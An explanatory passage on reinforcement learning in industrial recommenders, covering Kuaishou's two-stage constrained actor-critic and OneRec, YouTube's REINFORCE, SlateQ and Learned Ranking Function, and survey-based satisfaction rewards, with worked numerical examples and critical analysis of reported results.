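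In principle, adding the rewards before estimating their value loses nothing if the discount factors are equal, because the value of a sum is the sum of the values. In practice, a neural network called the critic learns the values by minimising squared error, so it learns mostly about whatever varies most. Suppose watch time has a standard deviation of 15 seconds, users like 1.6% of videos, and a like counts as much as 10 seconds of viewing. The variance of watch time is then 225 and that of the like term is about 1.6. Likes account for less than 1% of the variation in the combined reward, so a critic could ignore them with little increase in its error.

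Cai and colleagues therefore train a separate critic for each response. They tested this on one day of data with a shared discount factor of 0.95. The sum of the separate estimates correlated better with the actual totals than a single critic's estimates did, by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. They consider a difference of 0.1% significant.

### The two stages

The method belongs to a family called actor-critic, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates its value. After each step the algorithm computes the advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted:

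A = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. In the Fresh/Tired example with γ = 0.9, a feed that always shows quality has V(Fresh) = 7 and V(Tired) = 6.5. Showing bait to a Fresh user earns 1.0 immediately, but its advantage is 1.0 + 0.9 × 6.5 − 7 = −0.15, so the actor would learn to avoid it.

The first stage trains one actor and one critic for each secondary response and ignores watch time. This produces a policy that pursues only likes, another that pursues only shares, and so on. The second stage trains the watch-time policy, which maximises the watch-time advantage A₁ while staying close to every policy from the first stage. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

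D(π‖πᵢ) = Σ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / πᵢ(a|s) )

This is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is large when π often shows videos that πᵢ would rarely show. Each closeness limit gets a multiplier λᵢ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the best policy in closed form. With Λ for the sum of the multipliers,

π*(a|s) ∝ ∏ πᵢ(a|s)^(λᵢ/Λ) · exp( A₁(s, a) / Λ )

The sign ∝ means that the results must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The product is a weighted geometric mean of the first-stage policies, and the exponential gives more weight to videos with a high watch-time advantage. This advantage dominates when Λ is small and has little effect when Λ is large, which leaves a policy close to the geometric mean.

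For example, suppose the likes policy shows video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%, while the shares policy shows each half the time. Y's watch-time advantage is 2 units higher than X's. If both multipliers are 1, the geometric means of the two policies' probabilities are 0.63 for X and 0.32 for Y. The difference in watch-time advantage multiplies Y's figure by e^(2/2) = 2.72, which gives Y a probability of 58% after normalising. With both multipliers at 10, Y's probability is 36%, and with both at 0.1, the system almost always shows Y.

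Because the formula multiplies the policies, any one of them can greatly reduce Y's probability. If the shares policy showed Y only 1% of the time, Y's probability with multipliers of 1 would drop from 58% to 12%. If any policy gave Y a probability of zero, Y would never be shown, however much watch time it would bring. This would be useful if one of the policies avoided harm.

### Judging a new policy from an old log

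Cai and colleagues first tested the method on recorded data. The Yahoo test of LinUCB could discard every visit on which the algorithm chose a different article from the one shown, because Yahoo had picked the articles at random. An ordinary recommender does not choose at random, so its log over-represents the items it tended to show. Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each logged view by π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), where π is the policy being tested and π_β is the old policy that produced the log.

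Suppose that in 100 identical situations, the old policy showed video A 90 times and video B 10 times, and users watched A for 10 seconds and B for 20. A new policy would show B 80% of the time, so its true average watch time is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 seconds. In the old policy's log, each view of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and each view of B a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted average of the log is also 18 seconds.

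But ten views now carry 80% of the weight. If one of those ten people had put the phone down and let B play for 120 seconds, the estimate would have been 26. Sessions make this much worse because the weights of successive choices multiply. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 videos gives a weight of about a million. Using the full product gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over many logs, but its variance can make it useless.

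The test therefore uses only the ratio for the current video, caps it at a constant c, and divides by the total weight:

estimate = Σ w · r / Σ w, where w = min( c, π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) )

With a cap of 2, each view of B counts 2 instead of 8, and the estimate is (200 + 400)/(20 + 20) = 15 seconds. The abandoned phone would now add 5 seconds instead of 8. The cap lowers the variance but biases the estimate, pulling it away from the true 18 and towards the old policy's 11. Dividing by the total weight helps when the log is unrepresentative. If B had come up only five times in the 100 views, dividing the uncapped weighted sum by the number of views would give 10.1 seconds, while dividing it by the total weight would give 16.5. Cai and colleagues describe c only as a positive constant, so the size of the bias in their results is unknown.

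More seriously, because the estimate uses only the current video's ratio, it measures the average response per view in the situations that the old policy created. If the log came from a feed that always shows bait, the estimate would undervalue quality posts, as the one-impression test did in the Fresh/Tired example. So the offline test didn't measure the later effects of the method's choices, even though the method was designed to plan over a whole session.

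### Results on KuaiRand

The data came from KuaiRand, a public dataset with 68 million views by about 27,000 Kuaishou users. It includes videos that the app showed at random, from which *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) draws its test targets. Cai and colleagues kept only the 150 most-viewed of the dataset's more than 10 million videos. They used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, so the test doesn't show whether separate factors help.

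Across the full dataset, users clicked in 37.7% of views, liked in 1.6%, commented in 0.24% and gave a "hate" signal in 0.048%. The table compares four methods with an imitation baseline, a model trained to copy the logged recommendations. The last column rescores "hate" with discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to videos near the top of a method's ranking.

| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | "Hate" | "Hate", rescored |
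|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, single critic | +1.70% | +12.6% | +12.5% | +28.1% | +2.5% |
| Lagrangian, separate critics | +1.14% | +11.0% | +5.8% | −8.5% | −7.4% |
| Pareto | −7.4% | −4.9% | +5.2% | −57.0% | +3.8% |
| Two-stage | +2.23% | +18.8% | +15.6% | −18.8% | −1.2% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of separate critics. The rarest signal improved a great deal, as expected from the argument about drowned signals, but every other measure in the table got somewhat worse. Separate critics alone therefore do not explain the success of the two-stage method.

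The Pareto method looks for a point on the Pareto front without prioritising watch time. Cai and colleagues count its result as a failure because it reduced watch time. Someone who cared more about what users hate might prefer it to the two-stage result, and that preference would be consistent with the mathematics.

However, the baseline's "hate" rate was only 2.3 per 10,000 views, so a few heavily weighted events could change the "hate" figures substantially. Under the alternative measure, the Pareto method goes from best to worst on "hate", and the two-stage method's improvement nearly disappears. The two-stage method's watch-time gain also shrinks, from 2.23% to 0.39%. It still has the most likes and comments under that measure, but the offline evidence supports little beyond that.

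### The live test

On the live platform, the action was a list of numbers predicting the user's interest in various topics. The system compared this list with a similar description of each candidate video and showed the best match. It combined all the secondary responses into one signal, which recorded whether the user shared, downloaded or commented. It therefore had a single first-stage policy, optimised for any of these interactions, and the formula reduces to π₂(a|s) · exp(A₁/λ).

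Cai and colleagues split users at random into groups, trained the models for a couple of days, then stopped updating them and compared the groups within one day. The baseline was the platform's default ranking model, which had learned to predict the sum of the responses.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, single critic | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
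| First stage only (interactions) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage policy kept most of the first stage's gain in shares and downloads and added watch time. Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant on the platform. By that standard, the two-stage policy's watch time is clearly above the baseline's, but the 0.07-point difference from the single-critic method is too small to be significant. Its advantage over that method is in shares and downloads.

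Comments fell under all three methods, even the one that optimised only for interactions. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a natural trade-off between commenting and watching. The merged signal probably contributed, because a policy can raise the total through shares while comments decline. One day is also too short to tell whether people tire of the feed.

The live objectives included only watch time and interactions, and omitted the "hate" signal from the offline test. Under that reward, a video that provokes an angry comment scores higher than one that a user watches for the same time and enjoys without interacting.

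### Floors that the algorithm does not enforce

The original problem sets a minimum Cᵢ for each secondary response, but the algorithm does not use these minimums. The second stage replaces them with limits on the distance from other policies. Those limits also drop out, because the engineers set the multipliers directly, all to the same value. Staying close to the first-stage policies does not guarantee performance on the secondary responses, at least in the sense of the original problem, although according to the paper's abstract it "effectively guarantees" it.

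Keeping the watch-time policy close to a likes policy can help it meet a floor on likes, because two policies that almost always make the same choices will collect almost the same number of likes. But the watch-time policy can't be close to both a likes policy and a shares policy if those two disagree, and a fixed multiplier may not keep it close enough to meet a particular floor. Staying close can also rule out harmless changes, because if two videos are equally likely to be liked and the likes policy happens to favour one, the method discourages the other.

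An experiment on KuaiRand shows that the multiplier doesn't act like a true Lagrange multiplier on interactions, since raising one should never reduce interactions at the optimum. Cai and colleagues tried five values between 0.00001 and 0.1. Raising the multiplier reduced watch time, as expected, but interactions were highest at 0.0001 and lower at both smaller and larger values. Someone who found comments too low therefore could not rely on a larger multiplier to increase them.

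The substitution makes tuning easier, because one shared multiplier is a single setting, while searching for several multipliers takes many slow training runs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that separate values would probably perform better. The deployed system guarantees no minimum number of comments, so it is better described as trading watch time against similarity to other policies than as respecting limits.

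### OneRec and the return of the weighted sum

In 2025 Kuaishou began to replace the stages of its recommender with a single generative model called OneRec. The model represents each video as a short sequence of codes and predicts the codes of the next video much as a language model predicts words. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a 1.6% increase in watch time on the main feed. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) states that by June the model handled about a quarter of requests in the company's two main apps. It also mentions hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the platform.

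OneRec combines users' responses with a learned "P-Score". One neural network predicts a single number p for each user and video, and its training compares p with every response the user gave, each with a weight wₖ. The *OneRec Technical Report* presents this as a personalised improvement on adding up predictions with hand-set weights. The formula for the training loss suggests a smaller difference. If a user gives response k with probability qₖ, the value of p that minimises the loss is

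p = Σ wₖ · qₖ / Σ wₖ

which is a weighted average of the predicted responses. For example, with a weight of 1 on a long view and 4 on a like, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, p is (0.5 + 0.2)/5 = 0.14. People at Kuaishou still choose the weights, and these are the same for every user. A real network won't fit perfectly, so its scores may differ from this average, but the target is the scoring formula that platforms have used for years.

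The training also optimises only for the next video. For each sampled user, OneRec generates 512 candidates, scores them, and becomes more likely to produce those that scored above the average. There is no term for the value of the next state, so the problem is a contextual bandit, although OneRec's engineers call it reinforcement learning. The 2023 method, by contrast, planned to the end of the session. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists the failure to optimise long-term value directly as a limitation, noting that the system relies on rules that link short-term to long-term returns.

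In Kuaishou's experiments, the results depended heavily on the reward. With predicted viewing as the only reward, one version raised watch time by 5.2% over the old system, but the number of videos viewed fell by 15%, though most of that fall was already present before reinforcement learning. The same kind of training with the P-Score as the reward raised both watch time and the number of videos viewed. In the main live test, OneRec alone matched the old system on time spent in the app, but likes, follows and comments fell by 1.6% to 2.9% on the main feed. Using the reward model to pick among the generated videos turned these losses into gains and raised time in the app by 0.54%.

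One part of OneRec resembles a limit. The new model showed more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other material. When such videos exceed a set share f of the model's recommendations, the system multiplies their reward by a factor below 1. This discourages the excess without ruling it out. The penalty cut the videos' exposure by 9.6% while watch time stayed stable. The *OneRec Technical Report* calls the reward design as a whole "very rudimentary".

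The second version, from August 2025, learns from what users actually did. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched earlier videos of similar length. Views in the top quarter of a batch by this measure get a reward of +1, any video the user explicitly disliked gets −1, and everything else gets 0. Unlike the reward in the 2023 live test, this one accounts for displeasure, but only to a small extent. If dislikes are about as rare as "hate" signals in KuaiRand, there are about 500 positive examples for every negative one.

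In a comparison on the main feed, rewards from user behaviour raised time in the app slightly more than the reward model did (0.30% against 0.27%), but they raised comments much less (0.9% against 15.5%). The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* attributes this to how the two rewards are defined, since the behavioural reward is mostly watch time and the reward model blends several goals. A further test sent every request from a small group of users to the new system. Likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of new videos with little history fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on its Lite version. Reserved slots for new items address this problem, which no term in the behavioural reward covers.

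*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since added such quotas at Kuaishou, giving each goal a fixed share of the candidate videos and its own small add-on to a shared model. The version deployed on Kuaishou's Kwai app in Brazil had add-ons for watch time, shares and new content. A KL penalty keeps the watch-time add-on close to the general model, as in the 2023 method, but here it is mainly meant to stop the model from producing codes that match no video. In a seven-day test, time in the app rose by 0.37%, the number of devices that shared something by 0.19%, and the measure for new content by 2.09%.

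Unlike the floors of 2023, the quotas bind, but they apply to candidates rather than results, and later ranking stages still decide what people see. Kuaishou's main feed also still uses separate stages. *SWIM* (2026) describes a final step that builds about 70 possible lists from 60 candidates and picks the best, and its live test measured time in the app and retention over seven days. In November 2026, 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the company's quarterly results, put Kuaishou's daily users at a record 417 million. For advances in recommendation, it singles out GoalRank, a new generative model for the final reordering that increased the time users spend watching short videos.

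## YouTube: ranking a whole list for long-term satisfaction

Kuaishou's 2023 system chose one video at a time. YouTube's homepage and the column of suggestions beside a playing video show several at once, so each action is a whole slate of videos. If order counts, there are N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) ways to fill k places from N videos. That gives 720 possible slates for ten videos and three places, and about 10³⁰ for 1,000 videos and ten places.

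A system can't try 10³⁰ slates, so it has to learn about each slate from the results of others, and then find a good one within tens of milliseconds. YouTube's engineers have dealt with this by scoring each video separately and sorting by score, but it is difficult to find a score for which the sorted list is also the best list.

### Nominating several videos at once

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the models that select candidate videos for the homepage and the watch page. A separate model ranks the candidates, so this one influences the final list but doesn't order it. It assigns a probability π to each of millions of videos and learns with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each logged choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward covers activity such as watch time over the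 next 4 to 10 hours, and a video that the user didn't click gets a reward of zero. Importance weighting corrects for the bias in what the older systems that produced the log recommended.

REINFORCE in this form learns to pick a single best video, which is the wrong goal for a model that nominates many. Chen and colleagues assumed that a user responds to at most one video in a set, and that a video's return doesn't depend on what else is in the set. If the system draws K times at random, a video's chance of being in the set is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Learning to raise that chance, instead of π itself, multiplies each update by

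K · (1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 16, the multiplier is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, 3.3 at 10% and 0.08 at 30%. A video at 30% already has a 99.7% chance of being in the set, so raising its probability further gains almost nothing, and the remaining probability can go to other videos. In a simulation with one item worth 10, another worth 9 and eight worth 1 each, the ordinary method put nearly all its probability on the first item. The corrected method with K = 2 also gave a substantial share to the second.

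In a test on YouTube, importance weighting alone left viewing time unchanged but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. In a later test, the top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, and they counted this as an improvement too. Each improvement became the baseline for the next test, so, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the gains can't be added together.

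### SlateQ: valuing a list through its items

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, worked on the final ranking. Their method, SlateQ, makes two assumptions about users:

- The user picks one item from the slate or none. Someone who comes back for a second video counts as making a new choice in a new state.
- The reward and the next state depend only on the item picked. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that an unclicked thumbnail might make someone curious later, but treat this effect as small.

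Under these assumptions, the long-term value of a slate A in state s is

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks item i, and Q(s, i) is the long-term value if that happens. The system therefore needs to learn a value for each video rather than each slate. Platforms already predict clicks, which supplies the other half of the formula.

Choosing the best slate still takes some care, because videos compete for the same click. In the choice model that Ie and colleagues used, an item's chance of being picked is its share of the total appeal, including the appeal of picking nothing. Suppose a slate holds two videos. Video X has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, videos Y and Z each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1, and picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. Sorting by appeal times value puts X first, with 1.6. But X and Y together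 are worth (1.6 + 1)/4 = 0.65, while Y and Z are worth 2/3, because X takes clicks from videos with a higher value. Ie and colleagues showed that linear programming finds the exact best slate in a reasonable time, and that sorting can do arbitrarily badly in contrived cases.

The SlateQ experiments used simulated users who could see a video's topic but not its quality, and whose sessions lasted longer if the videos were good. Ranking by immediate engagement raised total engagement by 4.5% over random slates. SlateQ raised it by 5.8% with simple sorting and by 9.7% with the exact method. In a separate comparison, a model that learned a value for every slate gained 2.2%, against 6.3% for SlateQ with simple sorting, and took about six times as long to train.

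In a three-week test on the YouTube homepage, Ie and colleagues replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with SlateQ's estimate of long-term engagement and sorted videos by it. Engagement time rose consistently and significantly, though they plotted the gain without stating its size. Because the test measured time, it can't show whether the extra viewing was satisfying.

### The Learned Ranking Function

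About 95% of the engagement in that test came from the top three positions, but SlateQ's choice model ignores position. It also treats picking nothing as a choice with its own value, which many slate methods set to zero. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes position into account and changes how picking nothing is valued. YouTube first used the system on the watch page, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The system replaced a hand-designed formula whose settings engineers had tuned by automated search.

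The state is what the system knows about the user, plus the set of n candidate videos. The action is a permutation of all n videos, so there are six possible actions for three videos and about 3.6 million for ten. The reward is a list of numbers, and the problem is a constrained MDP with floors, like Kuaishou's.

Wu and colleagues used a cascade model of user behaviour. The user starts at the top and, at each video, either clicks, leaves the list or moves down to the next. Each video has its own probability of a click, c, and of the user leaving, l. A video's chance of getting the click is therefore its own c multiplied by 1 − c − l for every video above it. A user who reaches the bottom without clicking counts as leaving.

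A person who leaves the list may still open the homepage or search for something, so leaving has a value too. The lift of a video is the long-term reward after clicking it minus the long-term reward after leaving. As in SlateQ, the future is assumed to depend only on what the user clicks, if anything. The value of a list is then

value of leaving + Σ (chance of clicking video i) · (lift of video i)

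Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single reward, the best order sorts the videos by

score = c / (c + l) · lift

The fraction is the chance that a user who stops at this video stops by clicking. To see why the rule works, take two neighbouring videos with lifts L₁ and L₂, and write s for c + l. Putting the first video above the second contributes c₁L₁ + (1 − s₁)c₂L₂, and the reverse order contributes c₂L₂ + (1 − s₂)c₁L₁. Swapping them doesn't affect the videos below, because the chance of getting past both is the same in either order. The first order is better exactly when c₁L₁/s₁ is greater than c₂L₂/s₂. So if a list isn't sorted by score, swapping some pair of neighbours improves it. This means the system can sort the videos by score instead of searching through millions of permutations.

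### Three videos in order

Suppose leaving the list is worth 4 points of future satisfaction, and there are three candidates.

| Video | Click, c | Leave, l | Value if clicked | Lift | c / (c + l) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tutorial | 0.20 | 0.05 | 7 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Documentary | 0.15 | 0.35 | 10 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The best order is tutorial, documentary, prank. The tutorial contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Three-quarters of users go on to the documentary, which contributes 0.75 × 0.15 × 6 = 0.675. Half of those reach the prank, which contributes 0.375 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.15. With the 4 points for leaving, the list is worth 5.425.

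Three other sorting rules each give a different order. The table separates the value after a user clicks on the list from the value after a user leaves it.

| Sorted by | Order | After clicks | After leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click probability | Prank, tutorial, documentary | 3.26 | 1.78 | 5.04 |
| Click probability × lift | Documentary, tutorial, prank | 2.95 | 2.40 | 5.35 |
| Score, with leaving worth 0 | Tutorial, prank, documentary | 3.46 | 1.78 | 5.24 |
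| Score | Tutorial, documentary, prank | 3.28 | 2.15 | 5.43 |

Multiplying the click probability by the lift puts the documentary first, although a third of users leave when they see it and never reach the tutorial. If leaving is scored as zero, the prank moves up to second place, because any click then looks much better than none, even though clicking on the prank is worth only 1 point more than leaving.

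### How the system learns the lift

The real system estimates these quantities with small neural networks totaling about 10,000 parameters. Their inputs are a much larger model's click and watch-time predictions, plus facts about the user and the video. They train on the past few days of browsing. One network uses visits that ended without a click to learn the value of leaving. The lift network then learns how much to add to that value to match the rewards that followed each click. When Wu and colleagues instead predicted the two values separately and subtracted, satisfaction was 0.12% lower.

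The estimates come from comparing people who clicked with people who left, but YouTube didn't assign people to these groups at random. Someone who leaves may be tired or late for work. If the networks' inputs don't capture such differences, the lift will include some of their effect as well as the effect of the video.

### Resetting the weights automatically

The theorem covers one reward, so the system combines the lifts for its objectives in a weighted sum. With fixed weights, a routine change to the model could upset the balance between objectives. For example, if a new network's predictions for a secondary objective vary less than the old one's, the same weight gives that objective less influence on the order. Engineers often had to search for new weights after adding an input or changing the network's design.

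Wu and colleagues instead had the system recalculate the weights during training. It occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of a list, which gives a sample of responses less dependent on the current ranking. The system uses this sample to measure the correlation between the combined lift and the immediate reward for each secondary objective. It then chooses the weights that disturb the primary objective least while keeping each correlation above a target. With one secondary objective, this only requires solving a quadratic equation.

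Suppose the primary and secondary lifts vary equally and independently, and the secondary reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the secondary lift and none with the primary. If the secondary lift has a weight of w, the correlation between the combined lift and the secondary reward is 0.5w/√(1 + w²). A target of 0.3 requires w = 0.75. If a new network halves the spread of the secondary lift, the old weight gives a correlation of 0.18. The system then doubles the weight to 1.5, which restores the correlation to 0.3.

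One change to the network's design moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before this method and by 1.46% after it. Wu and colleagues consider 1.46% small for that metric, but they give only this one example and don't name the objective.

Unlike Kuaishou's algorithm, YouTube's enforces explicit limits. These limits apply to correlations with immediate rewards, whereas the original problem set minimums for long-term totals, so meeting the limits doesn't guarantee meeting those minimums. The method keeps a trade-off steady while engineers change other things, but people still choose the targets using live experiments.

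### Live results and the value of leaving

The first live version used fixed weights and sorted by click probability times lift. It raised the long-term satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the old formula (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Switching to the cascade model's fraction added 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%), so accounting for the people a video drives away mattered more than the initial change. The experiments lasted roughly a week, which is short for measuring long-term satisfaction.

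In another experiment, Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the platform-wide metric fell by 0.46%. In the three-video example, setting the value of leaving to zero likewise raises the value after clicks from 3.28 to 3.46 but lowers the total from 5.43 to 5.24.

Each ranking is optimal for its own model, and the models differ only in whether they count anything after the user leaves the list. A team that owned the watch page and was judged by that page's metric would have kept the ranking that was worse for YouTube. Likewise, the ranking that is better for YouTube may be worse for something outside it. If a user closes the app and calls a friend, the model counts only the satisfying visits to YouTube that follow.

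YouTube now routinely evaluates at least some watch-page changes this way. In *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how a change to YouTube's Watch Next suggestions affected both the suggestions themselves and the whole platform. "Valued watch time" rose by 0.19% for Watch Next and 0.08% for all of YouTube.

Outsiders can't check what such a figure means. Zhang and colleagues don't publish the exact formulas for their metrics because they are proprietary. Wu and colleagues say only that theirs measures users' satisfaction with what they watch and is similar to a metric based on predicted survey answers in an earlier Google paper. A gain of 0.66% might mean that many people were slightly happier with what they watched, that a few were much happier, or that the gain came partly from a change in what the prediction model scores highly.

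### Changes to the inputs and the reward

YouTube's more recent papers mostly improve what goes into the ranking. Zhang and colleagues describe a two-step design in which a large model predicts many possible user responses and a smaller policy uses those predictions to choose videos. Predicting each response separately loses information about how the responses are related. In one of their examples, 20% of users click and 10% save. If the two were independent, 2% would do both, but the true figure is 5%. People save some of the videos they click so they can watch them again, while for others one viewing is enough. Giving the homepage's ranking policy 11 predictions designed to capture such relationships cut low-quality impressions by 0.64% and raised engagement with Shorts by 0.10%.

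Satisfaction scores can also be systematically wrong. In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people give higher ratings to what they already know, so a system that learns from ratings keeps recommending the same channels. They correct for this by dividing each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to the user. For example, if a video from a favourite channel has a predicted rating of 4.4, equal to the average for such videos, its corrected score is 1. A video from an unknown channel with a predicted rating of 4.0, against an average of 3.6 for equally unfamiliar videos, scores 1.11 and ranks higher.

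YouTube has launched this correction. Ren and colleagues report that people spent a larger share of their time on content new to them while total watch time held steady. The size of the effect is unclear, however, because in their comparison with other methods, most of the estimates for their own method lie outside the confidence intervals printed beside them. The correction also treats the whole difference in ratings as bias, though some of it surely reflects people returning to channels because they like them.

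The choice of reward is becoming partly automated. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on large language models that propose, code and test new model designs and reward functions for YouTube. The Learned Ranking Function takes its reward as given, so changing the reward can change which list is best even if the ranking method stays the same.

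### What sorting leaves out

In the cascade model, the videos above a given video affect only whether the user reaches it. If the candidates included two nearly identical tutorials, ranking by the theorem would put them first and second, although someone who has just passed over one is unlikely to click on the other. YouTube handles variety in a later stage that reorders the list, and Wu and colleagues list merging the two stages as future work.

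Meta is trying to optimise the page as a whole. Qiu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization*, train a model that builds a page one item at a time. At each position, it tries several candidates, completes the page after each one, and has a separate evaluator score the finished pages. Training then makes the model more likely to choose the candidates that led to higher-scoring pages. For example, adding a second tutorial would lower a page's score if the evaluator had learned that duplicates waste space. The method outperformed the alternatives tested on two public datasets and on logged pages from industry, but another learned model supplied the scores, so these results depend on how well that model predicts people's reactions to pages.

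Netflix is exploring reinforcement learning for its whole homepage, according to *GenPage* (2026). Its page-level reward model is trained to predict the sum of the individual items' rewards. This can capture how one title draws attention from another. The reward would still leave out any benefit of the page that no single title gets credit for, such as giving a household something for everyone.

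## Surveys and return visits as measures of satisfaction

YouTube's ranking formula sorts videos by their predicted effect on satisfaction, which requires a way to measure satisfaction. Clicks are easy to record, because every recommendation produces a click or no click within seconds. A rating exists only if the platform asks for one and the user answers, and a return visit may come days later for reasons unrelated to the feed. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* that users answered about 2% of survey requests on the platform they studied at Google, and that only one in thousands of engagement signals came with a rating.

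### Who answers

Suppose a platform surveys 5,000 regular users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and 5,000 occasional users, 40% of whom are satisfied. Overall, 60% of users are satisfied. Regular users answer 3% of the time, which gives 150 answers, 120 of them positive. Occasional users answer 1% of the time, which gives 50 answers, 20 of them positive. In total, 140 of the 200 answers are positive, so the unweighted average is 70%.

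To correct this, an analyst weights each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, so an answer from an occasional user counts three times as much as one from a regular user. The average becomes (120 + 3 × 20)/(150 + 3 × 50) = 60%. Importance weighting of old logs uses the same arithmetic.

The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. Suppose dissatisfied occasional users mostly ignore the survey, and 30 of the 50 answers from that group are positive. The response rates haven't changed, so the weights haven't either, and the corrected average is (120 + 3 × 30)/300 = 70%. This may well happen in practice, since most answers in the Google data were favourable, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that people tend to respond about items they liked a lot.

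*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomised experiments don't remove the problem, because answering is still optional. If a new feed doesn't change anyone's satisfaction but makes regular users answer 5% of the time, the plain average in the example rises from 70% to 73%.

Platforms have too many kinds of user to correct for response rates with just two groups, so they predict each person's chance of answering. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020) trained one model to predict both responses and satisfaction, and weighted each rating by the inverse of the predicted response rate. At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (*Retentive Relevance*, 2025) calculated similar weights from age, region, activity and time on the platform. They trimmed extreme cases because an answer from someone with a 0.1%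 chance of responding would otherwise count as a thousand answers.

Weighting survey responses cannot recover the views of people whom the platform never surveys. Meta's survey appeared at random, including after videos that the user had skipped. Kuaishou's appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). If most viewers swipe away from a one-minute video within two seconds, its ratings can come only from the minority who stay for at least seven seconds.

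### Training a ranker on a few answers

Adding only the existing ratings to the reward would change very little, so the Google system predicts the missing ones. Christakopoulou and colleagues published a first version of this work in 2022. They don't name the platform, but the system extends the REINFORCE method that YouTube has used to nominate videos.

The nominating model gets a second output, which predicts whether the user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5. This output draws on what the rest of the network has learned about users and items from their behaviour. The engineers stop its training from changing the shared part of the network, so a small number of noisy ratings can't disturb it. If p is the predicted chance of a good rating, the reward is

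engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone watches one video for ten minutes, with p = 0.6, and another for six minutes, with p = 0.9. The first video scores higher on engagement alone, by 10 to 6. Multiplying by p narrows its lead to 6 against 5.4. Applying the threshold cuts the first video's score to 0 and leaves the second at 5.4, so the second ranks higher. In live tests, multiplying by p without a threshold reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly raise satisfying engagement.

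With the threshold, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93% in a test lasting over a month. The satisfaction scores came from a model separate from the reward model, but both predict survey answers, so a bias in who answers could affect both. Dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, which is better evidence because the reward model had not used these signals.

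Kuaishou's newer system uses survey answers directly. The survey asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain as answers. It appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those get an answer, so Kuaishou receives less than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep behavioural data from outweighing these answers, Li and colleagues give them a separate branch with a small set of parameters. Survey answers update only this branch, and behavioural data update only the main model, which takes the branch's output as an extra input.

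A further step trains the main model on pairs of videos, one with a better survey answer (x⁺) than the other (x⁻). It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on human preferences. If π is the main model's score and q is the survey branch's score, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(x⁺)/π(x⁻)) − log(q(x⁺)/q(x⁻)) ] )

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Reducing the loss makes the main model rank x⁺ further above x⁻. In ordinary DPO, q is a frozen earlier model that limits how far the new one drifts. Here q keeps learning, and the correction is stronger when the branch separates the two videos more clearly than the main model does. The effect is slight, however, because β is only 0.1. If the two log ratios differ by 2, the correction is proportional to 0.55 in one direction and 0.45 in the other, so its strength hardly depends on the branch.

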